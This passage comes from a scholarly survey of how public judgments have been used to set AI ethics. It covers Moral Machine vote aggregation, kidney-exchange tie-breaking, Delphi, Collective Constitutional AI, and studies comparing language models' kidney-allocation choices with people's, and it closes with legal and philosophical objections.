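The car spares the two elderly people because 0.93 is more than 0.83. But Ana and Carla both lean towards sparing the child, and the child would win by two votes to one if each person just voted for an outcome. Ben's choice wins because his preference is stronger. As with the AMCE, an average can differ from the majority's opinion.

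That may be reasonable if the weights measure how much people care. But the model infers them from choices alone, and voters who answer consistently get large weights. Suppose two voters would each spare the child in 79% of such crashes, and a third almost never would. Their score differences are 0.8, 0.8 and −3, which average −0.47, so the car spares the elderly people. If all three voted on many such crashes, about 53% of their votes would be to spare the child. The third voter has more influence than either of the others, perhaps only because she follows a simple rule. This weakens the claim that the system treats voters as equals.

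### Why the choice of voting rule seems not to matter

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Suppose 40 voters rank three options A, B, C, while 35 rank them C, B, A and 25 rank them B, C, A. A wins under plurality, which counts only first places. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 125 points to C's 95 and A's 80. Anyone who wants a machine to follow "the vote" therefore seems to need an argument for one rule over the others.

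Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids this problem. Their theorem covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Plurality, Borda and most other common rules qualify. Under any of these rules, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place.

The proof relies on a relation called swap dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the rest. If a rule nevertheless chose *b* and rejected *a*, then *b* should still win after the two are exchanged in the surplus rankings that favour *a*, because this only moves *b* up and *a* down. But the new set of ballots is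 the old one with the two names exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike must now choose *a* instead. This contradiction shows that no such rule could have rejected *a*.

They also proved that the system is stable under the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which chooses the option that beats the most others in head-to-head votes. If the car picks the ditch from four options and then finds that one of the other three is blocked, it still picks the ditch. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to weaker forms of dominance.

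These results describe the averaged model and reveal less about real voters than they might seem to. The model represents a population in which everybody has the same weights and people differ only through random noise. The three-way split between A, B and C could not occur in such a population. The voting rules agree because averaging has already removed the kind of disagreement that would make their results differ. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately, but acknowledged that their theory would then no longer apply.

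### How well the models represent the voters

To test the averaging step, the team compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count among a random sample of the voters' individual models. Over 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten, so little is lost by averaging the models instead of polling them. The test does not show that the individual models match the voters themselves. The team noted that they couldn't check this because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together.

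The models of individual visitors are open to doubt because each visitor answered only about 14 questions, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, the program picked the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time after 100. With 20 features, it was right 74.6% of the time after 30 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error in individual models to cancel out across a large population.

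Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to learn more from a few answers. They broke the characters down into 18 abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as "female" and "doctor". They also assumed that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, vary around a shared norm. Their program uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the norm and the individual weights together. When a person has given few answers, the estimates of her weights stay close to the group norm, and they depend more on her own answers as these accumulate. The program also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high value on infants usually put a high value on pregnant women too, an answer about one helps to estimate the weight of the other.

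Kim and colleagues tested the model on data from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors, drawing samples of up to 128 people. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. It did better than three simpler models, which left out individual differences, the group norm or both. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer scenarios where the model's predictions were less certain, which suggests that the model partly captured which dilemmas people find hard.

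However, the program assumes that people resemble their group, so if someone with unusual values answers only eight questions, it will partly treat her answers as noise and estimate weights closer to the norm than her real ones. This is sensible for prediction, but in a vote it would amount to moving her ballot towards the majority before counting it. Kim and colleagues left open how to combine the estimates into a decision.

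The choice of features matters at least as much as the estimates. Noothigattu and colleagues accepted that people may object to a car that considers gender or profession at all, and that their list leaves out the probability and severity of injuries. A fixed list may also miss how people's judgments depend on the situation. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses clustering and language models to identify moral contexts from human data. The results depended on how the researchers worded the instructions to the language model. With the same model, one wording led to seven clusters and another to 14.

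Using the website's data this way also raises a problem of consent. The website's creators set it up to study how people think about crashes. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the original team, realised only later that the data could also be used to automate decisions. Because visitors did not know they were casting votes, it is hard to argue that their answers bind anyone.

A smaller project avoided several of these problems. Some members of the team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food, to develop a program that chooses which organisation should receive each donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and how their answers would be used. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

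### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Kidney exchanges already give some patients priority over others. In the United States, a committee sets the priority weights, and its criteria include which hospital registered the patient-donor pair. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues instead used surveys to set their tie-breaking weights.

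The researchers asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty named age as relevant, though the instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised the number. The next most common answers were health problems linked to behaviour, such as drug use, and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys.

The researchers turned these three attributes into eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose who should get the kidney. The otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%.

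Freedman and colleagues converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people choose patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most popular patient gets a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the healthy one about 81% of the time. The score doesn't show that people consider saving the patient with cancer only 24% as valuable, because they may choose consistently between two patients while thinking the difference between them small. This misreading would do little harm here, though, because the order of the scores mattered far more than their size.

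The adapted program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score. The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years each. The ordinary and adapted programs each matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary program matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular.

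So the survey changed who got a kidney without reducing the number of transplants. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one thinks ties should be broken arbitrarily, as the ordinary program does. An arbitrary choice gives a 70-year-old heavy drinker the same chance as anyone else, which some people would call fair. Freedman and colleagues took no position on this. They did not put the program into use or recommend that an exchange adopt their weights.

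The scores also hide disagreement between participants. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that the original study estimated a single set of scores from everyone's pooled answers. If 80% of people always choose the younger patient and 20% always choose the older, the model gives the same scores as it would if everyone chose the younger patient 80% of the time.

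Surveys can also ask about whole policies instead of individual patients. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked 193 online workers to compare pairs of policies for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used British patient data to describe each policy by measures of its efficiency and fairness. Their program chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, then recommended a policy to that person. On the researchers' measure, its recommendations were 21% better than those based on randomly chosen questions. No hospital adopted a policy as a result. The study made recommendations only for individuals, so it did not have to choose one policy for people who disagreed.

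### Setting the cost of a perception error

How a self-driving car classifies what is in front of it is also a moral choice. Its image-recognition software might calculate that a shape ahead is 60% likely to be empty street and 40% likely to be a dog. Normally the software reports the more likely answer, street. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, point out that this treats every mistake as equally bad, although overlooking a dog is surely worse than braking for nothing.

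The alternative is to give each type of mistake a cost and choose the label with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of label k = Σᵧ c(k, y) × p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the object is y, and c(k, y) is the cost of labelling it k when it is y. If mistaking a dog for street costs 2 and mistaking street for a dog costs 1, the label "street" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and "dog" has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The software therefore labels the object a dog, even though it is probably street.

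The penalties assigned to different errors can make a large difference to pedestrians. If the only possibilities are a person and empty road, and missing a person is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the software will report a person whenever the probability is above 10%. If both errors are treated as equally bad, the probability must be above 50%. A higher penalty for missing people also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, and at some point nobody would want to use it.

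Chan and colleagues, who included researchers from Volkswagen, asked the public to set these costs. In an online survey between June 2019 and November 2020, participants looked at objects in photographs of street scenes and judged how serious it would be to mistake them for something else. They submitted 5,045 proposals. The answers differed significantly between men and women, and between the perspectives of a passenger and someone outside the car. When the researchers applied the different costs to the software, it varied in how reliably it detected pedestrians dangerously close to the car.

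The researchers neither recommended using the survey's costs in real cars nor advised against it. They studied only camera images, whereas self-driving cars usually also have sensors such as radar, which might catch what the camera software misses. Still, their example supports the argument that designers cannot avoid the decision, because engineers who never think about the costs set them all equal by default. Few people would choose equal costs if asked.

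### What a minority gets from averaging

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) showed that a minority gets its way in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, even though everyone's weights count equally in the average.

They imagined a population of two groups, in which all members of a group have the same preferences. A group's weights form an arrow, or vector, and only its direction matters, because doubling all the weights leaves the ranking of outcomes the same. If the car's dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. They never disagree at 0 degrees, disagree on half the dilemmas at 90 degrees, and disagree on all of them at 180 degrees.

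An example with two features shows what averaging does. The horizontal direction represents protecting passengers over pedestrians, and the vertical direction represents protecting the young over the old. A majority of 70% cares only about passengers, so its arrow is (1, 0). The other 30% care only about age, so their arrow is (0, 1). The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3), which points about 23 degrees away from the majority's arrow.

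The minority wins a dispute whenever the average disagrees with the majority. The share of disputes it wins is therefore the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. That is 23.2 / 90, or about 26%, a little less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

If the minority instead strongly favours pedestrians over passengers and cares less about age, with an arrow of (−0.87, 0.5), the groups are 150 degrees apart. The average is about (0.44, 0.15), which is 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins only 18.8 / 150, or about 12.5%, of the disputes. The larger group's weight mostly cancels the minority's opposition on the passenger question, so the average arrow is shorter but still points roughly the majority's way.

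| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Share of disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins, even though everyone is honest.

A defender of averaging could reply that majority voting is harsher on this minority, which would lose every dispute if the public voted on each dilemma separately. Averaging gives its views some weight, and it's not obvious that a group with 30% of the votes should win 30% of the time. But majority rule is easier to accept when people expect to be in the majority on some other question. A fixed crash rule gives the same people's views little weight in crash after crash, and those people may also be the ones the rule puts at risk.

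Feffer and colleagues' simple model assumes that each group is uniform. They acknowledged that real groups are not uniform, but made the assumption to isolate the effect of averaging and argued that the problem would remain in more varied populations. The exact percentages also depend on dilemmas being spread evenly in all directions, which nobody has shown to be true of real crashes.

### When voters exaggerate

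People who know how the system combines their answers may stop answering honestly. Feffer and colleagues modeled this as a game in which each group reports whatever preferences will bring the average closest to its real ones. They found that the majority can get exactly what it wants, whatever the minority reports.

In the example with a 90-degree angle, the majority wants (1, 0), but it can report about (0.90, −0.43), pretending to favour the old over the young. The average becomes 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), which is about (0.63, 0). This points in the direction the majority wanted, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26% to zero.

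The minority can't improve its position by changing its answer, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither group could do better by changing its answer alone. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium of this kind. If the two groups are similar in size and hold nearly opposite views, there may be no equilibrium. With a 30% minority, that happens once the angle between their views reaches about 155 degrees, and each group then always has a reason to change its answer in response to the other's.

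The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to exaggerate their preferences, since no car was going to act on their answers. Exaggerating was also harder because they answered questions about particular crashes and could not report their weights directly. But if a government announced that a survey would control the cars on its roads, organised groups would have a reason to work out which answers helped them most. Feffer and colleagues argued informally that voters would not need to coordinate, as long as they knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

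### Medians and lotteries

Medians are usually harder to manipulate than averages, because an extreme answer moves a median no further than a moderate one on the same side. One option is to take the median of the weights people give each feature. An individual then gains nothing by lying, though a group acting together still might. But if 70% of people have the same weights, those weights are the medians, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest. Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from everyone's weights. It has the same drawback in this example, and dishonest voters can sometimes manipulate it.

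Feffer and colleagues also considered choosing one person at random and following her preferences, which economists call random dictatorship. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a respondent's answers matter only if she is chosen, and then she gets whatever she asked for. A 30% minority has a 30% chance that the person chosen is one of its members, so on average it gets its proportionate share.

The effect depends on how often the draw takes place. With a single draw for all of a country's cars, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning every dispute and would otherwise lose them all. With a new draw for each crash, it would win about 30% of disputes over time. But two cars in identical situations might then do opposite things, and the person drawn might have views that nearly everyone finds appalling. Economists have long objected that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores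 everybody else's opinion. Designers could limit the danger by first ruling out some outcomes by law, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for their own system.

Feffer and colleagues did not think a better formula would be enough. They cited research suggesting that groups make better decisions when people discuss a question as well as vote on it, and they wanted disadvantaged groups especially to have a real say in those discussions. The Moral Machine's visitors judged the crashes on their own, so their answers cannot show whether discussion would have brought their views closer together.

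## Public judgments in the design of language models

The voting systems for self-driving cars rely on a short list of features, such as how many people are in danger and how old they are. Designers of language models, which are programs that reply to text with text, have no such list. One user asks whether to report a colleague who drinks at work, and the next wants a joke about his neighbours' religion. A model's reply may give advice or be an act in itself, and nobody can list every possible reply in advance and score it with averaged weights. Designers have instead used public judgments as training examples, as a source of written rules, and to test finished models.

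### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released a model called Delphi on 14 October 2021, with a paper and a public website. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Social media users began posting its answers almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the Delphi paper, reported more than four million queries.

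In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments they assembled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million concern everyday situations. The rest come from short moral stories, clear-cut ethical cases and material about social prejudice. The judges were online workers in the United States, most of them white and educated.

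The team began with UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5-11B (which has 11 billion adjustable numbers) with extra training on common-sense questions. That training mattered because moral judgments often depend on facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. The team then trained UNICORN to reproduce the crowd's judgment of each situation.

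On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5% for the later GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some sample judgments in its prompt, which closed more than two-thirds of the gap. Its lower score may therefore have reflected unfamiliarity with how these workers answered more than a lack of moral knowledge. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the 92.8% measures how well Delphi predicted these workers' judgments and is only weak evidence of how well it would predict anyone else's.

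A separate test used 259 situations in which extra details change the verdict. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Whenever an added detail moved people's judgment up or down, Delphi's moved in the same direction, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also counted the size of the change. A fixed list of features would handle cases like these poorly, because the relevant details differ between bears, phone calls and funerals.

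The team also tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, and in about 6% of those that mentioned wealth or class. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2%. Some of the failures may therefore have been reports that poor people are in fact denied certain rights. Delphi also judged it normal to eat with the left hand in India, although many people there consider it offensive.

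### The charge of a category error

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to basing models on public moral judgments at all. They compared the practice with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. They argued that moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check, so treating the crowd's average as correct is a category error. They also pointed out that in parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on the majority's judgments could inherit that hostility.

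Delphi's creators had called their model descriptive, meaning that it reported what people think without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues replied that a machine that answers "it's wrong" when a user types in a situation is telling the user what to do. A researcher describing a population can report both sides of a disagreement, but a model that has to give one verdict cannot, and training it on the majority's answer settles the matter without debate. The critics called this "populism without democracy", since the people whose judgments went into the model had no chance to argue with one another or to contest the result.

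Critics of Delphi also had narrower complaints. Many of its judgments were not moral ones. For example, it called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is sound medical advice rather than a moral judgment. Much of the underlying text came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. If a system built on Delphi harmed someone, it would also be hard to say who was responsible, because the crowdworkers never saw the new case and the model cannot be held accountable.

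Jiang and colleagues answered some of this in 2025. They had deliberately included manners and etiquette, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. They said they started from examples because anyone who programs principles into a machine has to choose the principles. Learning from many people's judgments, they argued, leaves less room for the researchers' own values, though they conceded that it leaves some. They maintained that Delphi predicts judgments and does not prescribe moral truth.

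But they agreed that crowd judgments are not enough. They cited the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's moral judgments and later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. The team built two hybrids along these lines. For the first, they collected new judgments on topics where the public had caught Delphi's mistakes, which reduced its failures on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second breaks a situation into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "saving your child", and gathers verdicts on the parts from Delphi and from ten written moral rules. It then discards the verdicts whose removal best restores consistency among the rest.

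This concedes much to the critics. The team could call Delphi's answers about poor people failures only by judging them against the Universal Declaration, a standard that did not come from the crowd. Their claim to be merely describing opinion is also hard to reconcile with some of Delphi's uses. They used it to pick the most ethical sentences for computer-written stories, and others used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In both cases, a prediction of what American crowdworkers would say determines what another program does. The critics preferred to make machines safe without having them make moral judgments, as engineers make cars safer with seat belts. That works for many products, but a chatbot has to reply somehow when a user asks whether to lie to her mother, and its designers have to choose that reply, even if it is a refusal.

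### Asking the public for rules

Members of the public can also help write the rules a model follows. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in light of a principle and rewrites it. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training makes answers like that one more likely. Whoever writes the principles therefore influences many answers without judging each one.

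About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to apply, then looked for statements with support across groups of participants who tended to vote alike. In outline, they measured this support by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with a statement.

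This scoring rule gives minorities more influence than the averaging used for cars. Suppose 70% of participants belong to one group and 30% to another. One statement has the support of 80% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller, and a second has the support of 95% and 35%. Each has the support of 77% of participants overall, but the first scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second only 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33. The smaller group can therefore keep out a rule it dislikes. However, the rules that survive tend to be ones hardly anyone disputes, so the constitution may contain no instructions for the model on contentious questions.

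The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. These results are encouraging but limited, because the organisers had decided which statements to remove, how to merge similar ones and how to turn them into training instructions.

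In 2025, OpenAI started instead from an existing document, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. To find out where the public disagreed with it, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests, then compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two largely agreed, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, adopting some and declining or postponing others. Because the company kept the final decision, the consultation has less democratic authority than a vote. But ranking replies can reveal disagreements that asking for abstract rules would miss, since people who all endorse "be respectful" can disagree about which of two replies is respectful.

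### Which principles people want

Several hundred organisations have published principles for AI, and some researchers have asked the public to rank these principles. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 11 principles from an earlier review of 84 documents that set out principles for AI. Their 829 participants lived in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, and then chose between two AI systems 11 times. The description of each system listed four of the principles, in phrases such as "designed to be fair in operation".

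Privacy came first overall, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The differences were modest. In Carroll and colleagues' statistical model, privacy had a coefficient of 0.226 and solidarity, the baseline, had 0. If two systems are otherwise alike, the chance that someone picks the one with privacy over the one with solidarity is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.226)), or about 56%.

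The small average conceals large differences between people. The researchers used the pattern of choices to sort participants into four groups:

| Group, as the researchers named it | Share of participants | What their choices favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Almost nothing, apart from a slight preference for responsibility |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Most principles, especially fairness and transparency |
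| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy, far ahead of everything else |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm, far ahead of everything else |

By the same calculation, a privacy-centric participant would pick privacy over solidarity about 83% of the time. Carroll and colleagues suggested that the largest group trusts institutions to oversee AI and sees no need to think about individual principles. That is possible, but people who found the task tedious, or saw little difference between the descriptions, would also have chosen almost at random.

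Answers also varied with the setting. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine, and fairness ranked first for loans. Chinese participants gave much less weight than average to privacy and to avoiding harm, and Australians gave more. A company that sells one model worldwide could not satisfy all of these groups with a single ranking.

The study deliberately asked people to choose as customers. Carroll and colleagues argue that companies will take ethics seriously if it attracts users, and that appeals to moral theory have not achieved much. Asking people as customers may help to explain why sustainability and solidarity did so badly, since their benefits go mostly to people other than the user. In the 2015 surveys, people were likewise keener on self-sacrificing cars for others than for themselves. The participants in Carroll's study might rank the principles differently if they were voting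 on a law.

Rankings of values also differ between groups. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 743 Americans, 755 crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI, and asked them to pick the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. The AI workers picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. When fairness conflicted with performance, the representative sample split almost evenly.

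About 52% of the AI workers called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and the researchers estimated that this political gap accounted for roughly a quarter of the difference over fairness. They had recruited most of the AI workers through an open call on Twitter, so AI workers in general may differ less from the public. The crowdworkers' priorities, by contrast, largely matched the representative sample's, which offers some support for projects like Delphi that rely on such workers. However, people agree more easily that safety matters than on whether a specific lie to a friend is wrong.

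Jakesch and colleagues did not think designers should simply adopt the public's priorities, because opinion research cannot replace ethical reasoning. They suggested that AI workers who go against a widely held preference should have to explain why. Survey results would then have a definite role but would not decide the outcome, much as the Moral Machine's creators proposed for expert commissions.

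### Comparing models with people

Survey answers can also serve as a standard for models that had no special training in morality. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully prepared scenarios. They warned that such tests may miss the moral reasoning that models would need in real use. (There is a separate debate about whether dilemmas make good tests at all.)

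*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with participants in earlier studies of kidney allocation. In one comparison, each of 14 questions described two patients by their age, drinking and number of dependent family members, and asked who should get the only kidney. The researchers put the whole series to each model 60 times.

The models generally agreed with most people when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. One can argue that a hospital should ignore patients' families, since childless people's lives matter just as much, but that would mean treating the two patients alike, not favouring the one with fewer dependents. The model's designers would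 want to look into this mismatch, but the moral argument, not the survey, shows that the model's answer is hard to defend.

Models and people also differed when considerations conflicted. The researchers gave the models the eight imaginary patients from the earlier study by Freedman and colleagues, who vary in age, drinking and health. All the models agreed with people about the two most deserving patients and the two least deserving. For the four in between, people usually put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. In another set of questions, models and people agreed closely where one patient had every advantage but often disagreed where people themselves were divided, so a test made up of easy cases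 would have missed the disagreement.

A mismatch of this kind shows that a model does not represent the people in the sample on those questions, but neither a mismatch nor a match shows whether the model is right. The human answers came mostly from Western, educated populations, and the questions left out medical compatibility and the rules that hospitals follow. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

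### Disagreement and indecision

People's answers varied far more than a model's repeated answers did. Across the 14 questions, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues regard this as a failure of alignment, because a model that always gives the same answer hides the disagreement among reasonable people.

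Whether a model should reproduce the public's disagreement depends on what the model is for. Suppose 83% of people would give a kidney to the first of two patients. A model that always picks the first patient would agree with a randomly chosen person 83% of the time. A model that picks the first patient in 83% of its answers and the second in 17% would agree with that person only 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of the time. It would also treat identical patients differently from one day to the next, which few people would accept from a hospital. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that a model should instead show several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. A doctor could then take the disagreement into account without leaving anyone's treatment to chance.

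The researchers then let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option fairly evenly across the questions, but the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, though it still used the coin much less often than people did. In case the coin was the problem, the researchers tried other wordings, including "both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", but the models still nearly always chose a patient. Someone who asks such a model for advice may therefore conclude that a hard question is easy.

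Further training improved the models' predictions of which patient people would choose more than their predictions of when people would leave the decision to a coin flip. The researchers trained four smaller models on the first 30 of 40 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on the last 10. One of these models, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58.0% of the choices correctly to 76.7%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 77.6% when trained on the same data. When the coin was an option, the trained models began to flip it, which they had never done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they picked a patient in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

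## The view that moral theory and law should set the rules

Some philosophers and lawyers want designers to start from moral theory and the law. They would object to a machine that followed public opinion without error, even if a survey had measured that opinion perfectly, because they think popularity is the wrong kind of reason for a car to kill one person and not another.

### The case for leaving surveys out

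Rights protect people from others, including majorities. A town may vote on where to build a swimming pool, but not on whether to take a healthy resident's organs, even if four patients need them and nearly everyone else is in favour. On this view, an elderly pedestrian likewise has a right not to be killed, and it would not be a right if a poll could remove it.

Public opinion also has a poor record. Whole societies have condoned slavery and racism, as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019). The Moral Machine's scenarios left out race and ethnicity, so a car that followed its data would not learn to favour one race. But leaving race out was an ethical choice that the website's creators made before anyone had answered a question. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker conclude that the data misdescribe cultures by omitting widespread prejudices,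 and are no guide to ethics because nobody has examined the remaining preferences, such as the one for sparing people of high status.

A designer should also be able to justify a rule to the people it harms. Suppose a car hits an elderly man to spare a child, and his widow asks why. The designer could answer that most visitors to a website would have made the same choice, but the widow might reasonably reply that those strangers had no authority over her husband's life. If the car had instead hit him to avoid killing two people, the designer could give her that reason. She might still disagree, but she could examine and dispute it.

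The philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine on several of these grounds in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He described the project as a four-step argument. Researchers find out what the public would prefer, and use this to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best possible programming. They then treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to kill people outside the vehicle to save those inside. Harris rejected all four steps and called the project "useless". Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, recount that he compared the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. He thought public morality had developed over a long time through history, art and personal experience, and that quick clicks in something like a computer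 game did not express it.

The creators wanted survey results to inform experts and did not claim that a majority could make killing permissible, so Harris's four steps don't describe their position fairly. His objection applies better to the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, which would act on the public's preferences wherever the law gave no answer.

### What the law rules out

Harris also accused the researchers of ignoring the law. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their comatose cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. The court rejected necessity as a defence. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although it knew the weaker girl would die, but only after a careful legal process, and it stated that the judgment set no precedent. Harris concluded that manufacturers cannot assume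 their cars may kill innocent road users whenever this saves somebody else.

Paulo and colleagues accept that the law limits what manufacturers may do, but think Harris concludes too much from these cases. Parliaments can change the law and may consult the public before they do. The law also differs between countries. They argue that under German doctrine the sailors' act would have been unlawful but excusable, and a court would not have punished them, because the law cannot require people to sacrifice their own lives.

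Judging a person after an emergency is different from writing a rule in advance. In 1951, the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel asked whether the official was culpable. A court can excuse the official without implying that the railway should install a machine that does the same thing every time.

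In a constitutional democracy, the laws a parliament passes must respect fundamental rights, even when those laws are very popular. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich summarises an article in which three of its researchers argue that policymakers who adopted the Moral Machine's findings would violate human rights law and human dignity by denying some people an equal right to life. This objection is strong against a rule that favours people of high status, but much weaker against one that puts people before pets.

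Paulo and colleagues agree that some majorities should not count. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes to spare the elderly, the vote looks more like self-protection than moral judgment. But they point out that just because majorities can be wrong doesn't mean that they usually are, or that individual philosophers are more often right.

### One crash and three theories

To replace surveys, moral theory has to tell designers what the car with failed brakes should do when it must kill either one child or two elderly people. Suppose the child would otherwise live another 75 years, and each elderly person another ten.

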